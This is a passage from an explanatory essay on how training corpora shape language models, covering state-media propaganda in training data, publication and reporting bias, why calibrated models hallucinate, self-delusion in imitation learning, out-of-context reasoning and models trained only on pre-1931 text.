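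The comparison with unscripted articles suggests that the government's scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese news about the same events. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not how much more favorable it was or whether it was false. Waight and colleagues say they can't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. They trained their model on the state's articles after everything else except the final instruction tuning, and later examples probably influence a model more.

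If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should answer more favorably in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more on text in the language of the question. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each came from. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, about chance.

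The researchers also used models as judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o itself. With Claude Opus as the judge, it was 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Opus itself. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Chinese authors might write more favorably about China even without state influence, so a difference between languages doesn't prove that the state caused it. Waight and colleagues say their main task is to separate these two explanations. They found that several models were more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, which national pride would not easily explain.

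The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. When a country had less press freedom, models' answers about it tended to be more favorable in its own language, relative to English. The pattern did not appear in answers about the United States or China. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

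They argue that although no single study is decisive, state control of the media best explains all six. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown because nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that was not trained on the state's text. Many of the models they tested are old, though they report repeating the memorization test, the China comparison and the 37-country audit with the newest models available at publication.

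Controlling a model directly probably affects its answers more than controlling its sources does. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave answers more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the prompts. That comparison includes the effects of anything DeepSeek did after prediction training.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the corpus and mostly confined to one country. The point about consistency fits Krestnikov's experiments, in which networks favored correct solutions over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

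### State media from 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a widely used family of open training corpora. It counts public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but distinguishes outlets with independent editors from those that a government controls. In the English data, government-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

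Two changes caused most of the increase. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level because the outlets, though still publishing, blocked the programs that collect web pages.

The 93% is a share of state media pages, and both kinds of state media together made up only about 0.2% to 0.6% of all English pages. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every earlier year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

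State media are much more prominent in some less widely used languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, mostly from controlled outlets. For Chinese, they supply only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora, and Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also found the state's wording on other sites.

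A chatbot may also come across state media when it searches the web for an answer. To study this, Li and colleagues gave four models articles to read before asking which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Reading state media made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and more in 2. The researchers treat agreement with Wikipedia as a measure of factuality, which is questionable for territorial disputes and favors models that read Wikipedia instead. They also found, without relying on Wikipedia as the standard, that a model's answers were more consistent across languages when it read articles from all the countries claiming a territory than when it read only those from the country associated with the question's language.

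### The Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a report on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. In the report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots rather than human readers. They found that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. According to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*, the chatbots debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no real answer 18% of the time.

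In October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* Only 5% of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda website, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source.

The prompts were different enough that the two rates can't be compared directly. NewsGuard tested 15 false claims, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Alyukov and colleagues asked 13 questions:

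- Five came from NewsGuard's report, such as whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the social network Truth Social.
- Three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.
- Five imitated obscure stories on Pravda websites, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

They asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, which may have encouraged the chatbots to check. They describe NewsGuard's prompts, by contrast, as obscure and designed to get around safety filters. They also criticize the company for not publishing all the prompts or explaining how it classified the answers.

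Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The published breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims, so the accusation is hard to assess without seeing the answers. Timing may have mattered too, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report appeared, and by then the chatbots could have found more reliable information about some of the claims.

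All 34 citations of Pravda websites came in response to the narrower questions, and none came in answers about the three well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search turns up mostly poor sources. The pattern is good evidence that the network had little influence on questions that reputable journalists had covered. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist could choose topics that nobody else has covered. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but doubt it, since the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

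The dispute also confuses text a chatbot learned in training with text it finds through web search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes the articles as part of the training data, while NewsGuard's summary refers to "retrieved data". A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has probably just found it through a search, and deleting the page from the search results would solve that problem but would not remove a claim the model learned in training. Neither audit separated the two routes, so neither shows that the network changed what any model learned. Memorization tests with web search switched off would be better evidence.

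Text written to influence its readers could still reach a model through training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda websites, and AI companies commonly train on Wikipedia.

### Text that never appears

Waight and colleagues point out that the Chinese state, besides publishing text, uses censorship to remove criticism that might otherwise have reached the training data. A censor's omissions all favor one side, unlike the many things writers leave out for innocent reasons, such as thinking them too obvious to mention.

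Suppose experts write 100 assessments of a new policy, of which about 70 will be favorable if the policy works and about 30 if it doesn't. An editor publishes only the favorable ones. Every published assessment is then favorable whether or not the policy works, so its being favorable has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. The number of published assessments is still informative, but only to a reader who knows that the experts wrote about 100. Without knowing that, a reader who finds 30 favorable assessments can't tell whether the policy failed and the experts wrote 100, or it worked and they wrote 43.

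Medical regulators sometimes know how many studies were done. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had records of 74 trials and considered 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were missing from the journals, 11 appeared in articles that made the result look positive, and only 3 appeared as the agency had judged them. Someone reading the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials were positive, compared with 51% in the agency's files.

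A model trained only on the journals would have the same problem. It could not recover the results of the 22 missing trials. It might recover the results behind the 11 misleading articles, because an article with a favorable conclusion may still contain unfavorable numbers.

An accurately reported finding may still be partly due to luck, especially if journals prefer striking results. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions.

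A paper's wording gives some indication of whether its finding will replicate. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the Deep Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model on the text of papers whose findings other scientists had tried to replicate. On papers it had not seen, the model predicted the outcome correctly 65% to 78% of the time, about as well as prediction markets among researchers.

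Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing a paper's field. In the 2015 project, about half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. The model also had to be trained on the results of real replications. From the papers alone, it might have learned to distinguish two styles of writing, but not which style went with findings that replicate.

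## Facts that nobody wrote down

Most of what a corpus leaves out was never written down, rather than removed by censors or passed over by journals that prefer striking results. People rarely write what every reader already knows. Most people's birthdays never come up. A doctor writes down a diagnosis but not everything visible on the scan. A predictor can often infer the obvious facts from indirect signs, but it can only guess a stranger's birthday, and without the scan it can only learn how often doctors give each diagnosis.

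### What goes without saying

In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used counts like these to show reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The same text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

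One proposed explanation for why some common facts go unwritten is Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People say "a blue pencil" but seldom "a yellow pencil", because they expect pencils to be yellow. People also prefer to write about things that interest them, so they write about murders more than breathing.

People write about murder more often than breathing, so a program that treated frequency in text as frequency in the world would rank murder as more common. But obvious facts still influence what people write. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. If people had three legs, the text on the web would be different, so the number of legs can be inferred from the text even if nobody states it.

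Larger models seem to pick up some of these indirect signs. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) confirmed that writers are less likely to mention the colour of things that have one typical colour. Smaller models such as GPT-2 exaggerated this kind of bias. However, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that much larger text-only models could overcome some of it when asked for objects' typical colours.

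### What captions leave out

Reporting bias is harder to overcome when a model needs the missing words to connect a picture with an idea. Someone posting a photo from a stadium writes "at the game today!", not "37 people standing behind a field". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues studied four kinds of information that captions tend to omit in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026): where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or will happen next.

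They estimated how often each kind appears in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. They also paid people to caption 100 photographs, using either the instructions from the older COCO dataset or new instructions that asked for all four kinds.

| Information | Share of LAION-2B captions | Captions out of 100 with COCO's instructions | Captions out of 100 when asked for all four |
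|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 8 | 14 |
| Number | 1.7% | 23 | 39 |
| Absence | 0.1% | 2 | 52 |
| Time | 0.2% | 2 | 44 |

People could easily provide the information but mostly didn't unless asked. When they followed another dataset's instructions to include numbers and positions, they included more of both, but only one caption in 100 mentioned time.

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, to find out whether more data would help. The versions differed in network size, dataset size (80 million to 2 billion images) and training time. Scaling up didn't improve performance on position or time, and it barely helped with absence. It helped with counting, but reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

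The absence test showed an object and offered four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red". The five main OpenCLIP models scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that ignores "not" picks a caption naming a property the object has, which is wrong. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered the scores on three of the four tests.

The paper's title overstates these results. The scaling experiment covered only one family of models, which matches captions to images and doesn't generate text. LLaVA-1.5 does generate text, and its score on position rose from 37.6% to 61.7% when its size increased from 7 to 13 billion parameters, though its other three scores changed little. OpenAI's o1, now several generations old, scored 97.6% on position and 97.0% on time, but 64.7% on absence. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, so the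 reason for o1's success is unclear.

Adding the missing information helped a little in one direct test. Kamath and colleagues further trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The counting examples came from an existing dataset, not from captions written to the new instructions, which nobody has yet used to train a large model.

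### Facts with no pattern

Obvious facts leave traces in text even when nobody writes them down, because they affect many other things people say. A stranger's birthday affects very little of what people say, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help to guess it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor will make up facts of this kind even if every sentence in its corpus is true.

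The proof needs an estimate of how much the corpus is missing. Suppose it contains *n* statements of birthdays. Remove one at random and ask whether the remaining statements mention the same birthday. They don't if the removed statement was the only one about that person, so the chance is

$$s=\frac{\text{number of birthdays stated exactly once}}{n}$$

A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so *s* also estimates the chance that the next statement will give a birthday the corpus doesn't contain. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

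If *s* is 20%, about one in five new statements would concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A model is calibrated if, for each group of statements to which it gives the same probability, the group's total probability matches how often those statements occur in new text. A model that only repeated birthdays from its corpus would not be calibrated, because it would leave no probability for the unseen 20%. A calibrated model has to produce statements about these people's birthdays about as often as the source does. But it can't tell each person's right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

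The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{35+6\ln n}{\sqrt n}-\delta$$

where *W* is the number of wrong answers to each question and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose the corpus has 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them the only one about that person, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The bound is then 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0, or about 18%. A matching theorem shows that some calibrated model would achieve an error rate of at most about 20.1%. With only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, because the third term is much larger.

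The 20% is a share of statements, not of people, so a celebrity whose birthday appears 10,000 times counts 10,000 times. The error rate assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the source mentions it. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would get more wrong answers. The model might remember every birthday mentioned only once, and the bound would still hold because of its errors about people it never read about.

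The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The training statements are true, and each is an independent draw from the same source as new text.
- The facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the corpus makes one unseen answer more likely than another.
- There are many more plausible false statements than true ones.
- The model is close to calibrated.

Prediction training tends to make a model calibrated, since the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the text's.

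The second assumption excludes arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. The bound also does not apply to facts that tend to appear many times, because few of them are missing from the corpus. Kalai and Vempala give the example of published articles' titles, which appear in several places because authors advertise their work. When a model invents an article, the cause is probably something else, such as limited capacity. More text may not help much with rarer facts, because in many collections the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows.

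In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. These models chose each item based only on the previous one, so they could also produce errors by joining the start of one film's entry to the end of another's.

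Miao and Kearns then deliberately made a small language model overconfident by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times near the end of training. False statements fell by about 40%, probably because the model kept more to facts it had learned well. The drop doesn't mean it learned more birthdays. In two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end increased false statements, and only repetition at the start reduced them, by 8% to 10%.

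### Declining to answer

A system can avoid these errors by not guessing. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of answers with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it predicts text poorly, because people who don't know a birthday usually don't write about it. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text.

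Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under similar assumptions that any model that puts substantial probability on statements outside its training data will probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. In their framework, as in Kalai and Vempala's, a statement counts as true only if the source of the corpus could have produced it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to new statements that a model can derive from old ones.

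Chatbots could learn to decline to answer in later training, but common tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing a birthday has an expected score of about −9.

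### The doctor who saw the scan

Many sentences in a corpus were written by someone who knew the answer. Suppose a model is trained on doctors' reports on injured wrists but not on the scans. One patient in five has a fracture. Doctors write "fracture" for 95% of the patients who have one and for 5% of those who don't, so the word appears in 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23%, of reports. If nothing earlier in the report hints at the result, the best possible predictor gives "fracture" a probability of 0.23 for every patient.

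The model can do harm when it writes reports itself. It generates "fracture" 23% of the time. In the training reports, 83% of the patients whose doctors wrote "fracture" had one, so the model continues as if this patient probably has one too, perhaps by recommending a cast. But it generated the word without any information about the wrist, so the chance of a fracture is still 20%.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion and analyzes it causally. A hidden fact θ, here the state of the wrist, influences both the doctor's word *a* and what happens later. A reader who sees a doctor's word should therefore use Bayes' rule to compute *P*(θ | *a*), which is 0.83 for a fracture.

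If the model produced the word without access to θ, the word isn't evidence:

$$P(\theta\mid do(a))=P(\theta)$$

The notation *do*(*a*) means that something set *a* from outside, without regard to θ. In the example, the probability of a fracture stays at 0.20.

Later evidence doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose the patient then moves the wrist without pain, which 10% of patients with fractures and 70% of patients without them can do. The correct probability of a fracture falls from 20% to about 3%. A model that treated its own statement as a doctor's would lower its estimate from 83% to only about 40%.

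The 83% figure is correct as a prediction about doctors' reports, and the error appears only when the model's output becomes its input. To avoid the error, the model must track which words it generated and account for cause and effect. The problem doesn't arise in fiction, where a character has a fracture because the novelist writes that they do. It also doesn't arise if the prompt describes the scan well enough to determine the diagnosis, because the model's own word then adds no information.

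### Learning what the expert could see

A model that gets feedback can sometimes discover what the expert knew. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a game with five levers, only one of which is correct in each round. Only the expert knows which one, but after each pull the learner gets a signal, sometimes wrong, of whether the lever was correct.

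A learner trained only on recordings of the expert often picked a lever at random and kept pulling it. In the recordings, the lever the expert had been pulling was nearly always the right one, so the learner treated its own first pull as strong evidence that it had chosen correctly. In one setting, it was still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. In other settings it succeeded, and small changes in the error rates could determine whether it did. Learners that treated their own pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

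Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result: a learner that acts for itself during training, with access to the expert or the environment, can match the expert's average performance in the long run. This requires that the hidden fact stays fixed, that feedback eventually reveals it, and that early mistakes are recoverable. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a diagram of what causes what to test whether imitation is possible when the expert sees more than the learner. A later framework, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), also covers hidden facts that change along the way. None of these results would help the model with the wrist if it never received further information.

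### Made-up comparisons in radiology reports

Radiologists often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, using phrases such as "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". A model that gets only the current scan can learn these phrases but has nothing to compare the scan with. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of its model's reports referred to earlier scans that the model had never received. When the researchers removed sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the references fell by 99.8% and a measure of the reports' clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%.

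This simple fix worked well, but it relied on a program being able to recognize the offending sentences by their wording. That method can't catch an unfounded "There is a fracture," because the sentence is worded the same whether or not the model has any basis for it.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model used the image either. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested several models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model that received only the text of the questions got 55.3% right, a higher score than those of two models that also received the X-rays. Four others did use the images, but when the researchers swapped in an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right, these models repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right.

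A model may also defend a guess as firmly as an informed answer. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) compared a model's diagnoses on 60 exam questions when it was given the real image and when it was given a blank one. When the researchers claimed that other experts disagreed, the model abandoned 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When they only expressed doubt, it abandoned 62.5% with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. The experiment is small and doesn't test for self-delusion directly, but it gives no reason to treat firmness as a sign that the model used the image.

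### Training on answers the model can't know

The same mismatch can arise when developers train a chatbot on answers written by people. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the person writing an answer may know more than the model. If the person correctly gives an obscure birthday that the model has never seen, the model might learn to give dates for people it knows nothing about.

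Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers in the unfamiliar examples from their later training. Developers could therefore teach a model to say "I don't know" to such questions by replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know".

Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that models learned new facts much more slowly than examples that matched what they already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. As the model learned the unknown facts, its accuracy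 on other facts it had known fell from 93% to 78%. There was no such drop when they trained it only on known facts.

A further experiment tested whether the model was learning to guess or whether the new facts were interfering with old ones. The model learned the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. Training on a million realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, but random codes reduced it by at most 4. Learning to guess should have done similar damage in both cases, so interference between similar names is the better explanation here.

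This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' findings because the two teams measured different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted mistakes on questions the model used to get right, whereas Kang and colleagues looked at questions it never had a basis to answer. Penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The second kind of error needs a different remedy, because this penalty doesn't teach the model to decline questions it has no basis to answer, such as one about a stranger's birthday.

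### Skills and secrets

Some knowledge stays out of text because people can't put it into words. Gordon and Van Durme mention things people learn by handling objects before they can talk. Many adult skills are similar. Cyclists stay upright by making small handlebar movements that few of them could describe accurately. Manuals tell beginners to look ahead and keep pedalling, and more manuals would mostly repeat this advice. A model might calculate some of the movements from physics texts, but a particular rider's timing is more likely to be found in recordings from sensors on the bicycle.

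Secrets are missing from the corpus because their owners keep them out. If someone picks a password at random and tells nobody, no number of web pages is enough to work it out. An encrypted message is different because the encrypted text depends on the secret. Kalai and colleagues use decryption as an example of a question whose answer exists but may be too hard to compute. With many ciphers, the encrypted text determines the message, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to recover it. A one-time pad uses a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, so every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. Even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the message without another source, such as a leaked copy of the key.

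## Answers that follow from the text without appearing in it

Some answers have never been written down, but the corpus leaves only one possibility for each, unlike for a message encrypted with a one-time pad. Suppose no page gives the year a bridge opened, but a local history mentions that it opened on the mayor's fiftieth birthday, and an obituary says that the mayor was born in 1882. Anyone who reads both can work out that the bridge opened in 1932. But an engineer would have to test the bridge to find out how much weight it can carry today, after decades of rust.

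*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference. For an input *X* and a correct answer *Y*, it defines a reliability ceiling:

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing *X*, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. No model of any size that receives only *X* can score above the ceiling on this measure. The formula also applies when *X* is everything a learner has read. If the text reveals only that Adam Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, about 91 of the 365 possible dates remain, and the ceiling is ln(365/91)/ln 365, or about 24%, compared with 100% for the bridge.

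The ceiling ignores how hard the answer is to compute, so it is also 100% for the prime factors of a thousand-digit number.

### Naming a city from its distances

The evidence for an unstated fact may be spread over thousands of documents, each useless on its own. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine such evidence during training. They wanted to know whether, if developers censored a dangerous fact from the corpus, a model could reconstruct it from the remaining hints.

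Researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on statements of the distance and direction from a place called "City 50337" to various known cities. One statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third identifies the right one, which is Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't copy the location of a close neighbor. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorized. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements per city.

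None of the training examples named the hidden cities. When the researchers asked for the names, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the models gave the right city 56% of the time on average. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighboring countries.

The training loss gives a strong incentive to identify the city, because knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps the model predict all 5,000 statements about it. Identifying the culprit in a detective novel may help with only one token.

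In another task, the models saw individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models weren't very accurate when asked for the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin tended to give "80%" a higher probability. This let the researchers identify the coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often write down the function that connected them, including unusual ones such as *x* + 883.

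The models probably made the inference during training, rather than recalling memorized examples when questioned and working out the answer then. To check, the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt, again without letting it reason in writing. It did worse than the trained models on every task and essentially failed on the cities and coins.

The method was unreliable, especially for complicated functions. The training data also made the task easier than a real corpus would, because every example belonged to one narrow task and nearly always attached the evidence to a consistent name. In a version without names, the model had to discover that two functions were producing the data, and its accuracy was poor, though better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter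 for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and both models are now several generations old.

### Reasoning without writing it down

Owain Evans uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires some reasoning, but the steps appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer "Camilo José Cela" immediately, a model has to connect Swift to 1989 and 1989 to Cela. Researchers often can't be sure that a model didn't memorize such an answer, but memorization is less likely here because few people have probably written about Cela and Swift together.

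Models have become better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in further training, but could succeed when one was real. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested newer models on real facts they already knew. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

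The task is much easier for a model that can write "1989" first, as with the two experts' facts about Glimmerhold. Even then, the model has to work out which facts to look up. The question about Taylor Swift mentions both facts it needs, but a question about the year the bridge opened doesn't indicate that the mayor's birthday is relevant.

Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that this kind of training often has the same effect as adding a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the network's internal activations. If that happened with City 50337, training may have adjusted the vector until it pointed towards what the model already knew about Paris. This would still count as inference, because the distances favor Paris over every other city. But it would rely on the model already having a concept of Paris, and a discovery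 that needs a new concept may be much harder.

The same process can also produce mistakes. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models draw conclusions from new facts by associating concepts, and that this explains both their correct deductions and some of their hallucinations.

### A model that stops in 1930

It is hard to show that a modern model inferred an answer, because the answer may be in its corpus. Some researchers therefore train models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

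They first measured the model's surprise at later history, meaning its prediction loss per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This is a weak test of foresight because new events bring new words. A model that confidently predicted a satellite launch would still have a high loss on the name "Sputnik".

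They also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. Each model got 100 attempts at each problem in a standard set of Python exercises, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples. Models trained on old text improved slowly with scale but did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. The old-text models' correct programs were all simple one-liners or small changes to an example.

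In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but in 100 attempts the model could also have copied the function and changed the right character by luck. The examples also gave the model information that nobody had in 1930, so the exercise tests how well it learns from a prompt more than what it can infer from old books.

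On general tests, talkie did worse than a model with the same design and training computation that was trained on text from today's web. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number skills. Bad scans probably explain some of the remaining difference. For the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

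Some text from after the cutoff also leaked into the training data. Asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some New Deal legislation. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They may have affected the surprise test, since leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s would make events in those decades look more predictable than they were.

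### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. Existing models are poorly suited to testing this. Talkie's corpus ends 15 years after Einstein's discovery. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis uses text from before 1900, so it also lacks special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Researchers can describe later physics to such a model in a prompt, but choosing which experiments to describe is already part of the physicist's work.

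*Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) lists several models trained on old text, including one with 7 billion parameters and "1913" in its name, which is closer to the right date. Constantin trained a small model with a cutoff of 1900 and warns that limiting text to an exact year is error-prone.

Text available by 1911 contained much of what Einstein needed, including special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and the observation that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Much of this work was in German, so a mostly English corpus like talkie's would miss some of it. Other explanations also remained possible, such as unseen matter near the Sun disturbing Mercury. A model could at most have proposed general relativity as a good candidate. Testing the theory's prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight required new observations, which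 astronomers made during an eclipse in 1919.

If a model like talkie failed to find the theory, that would be weak evidence about larger models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is still far weaker than today's models. If a model succeeded, it might have learned the theory from modern text that leaked into the corpus. Even if a filter missed only one token in a million, a corpus of talkie's size would contain 260,000 modern tokens, more than enough to explain relativity. Modern knowledge could also have leaked into talkie's chat version, because its developers used modern Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

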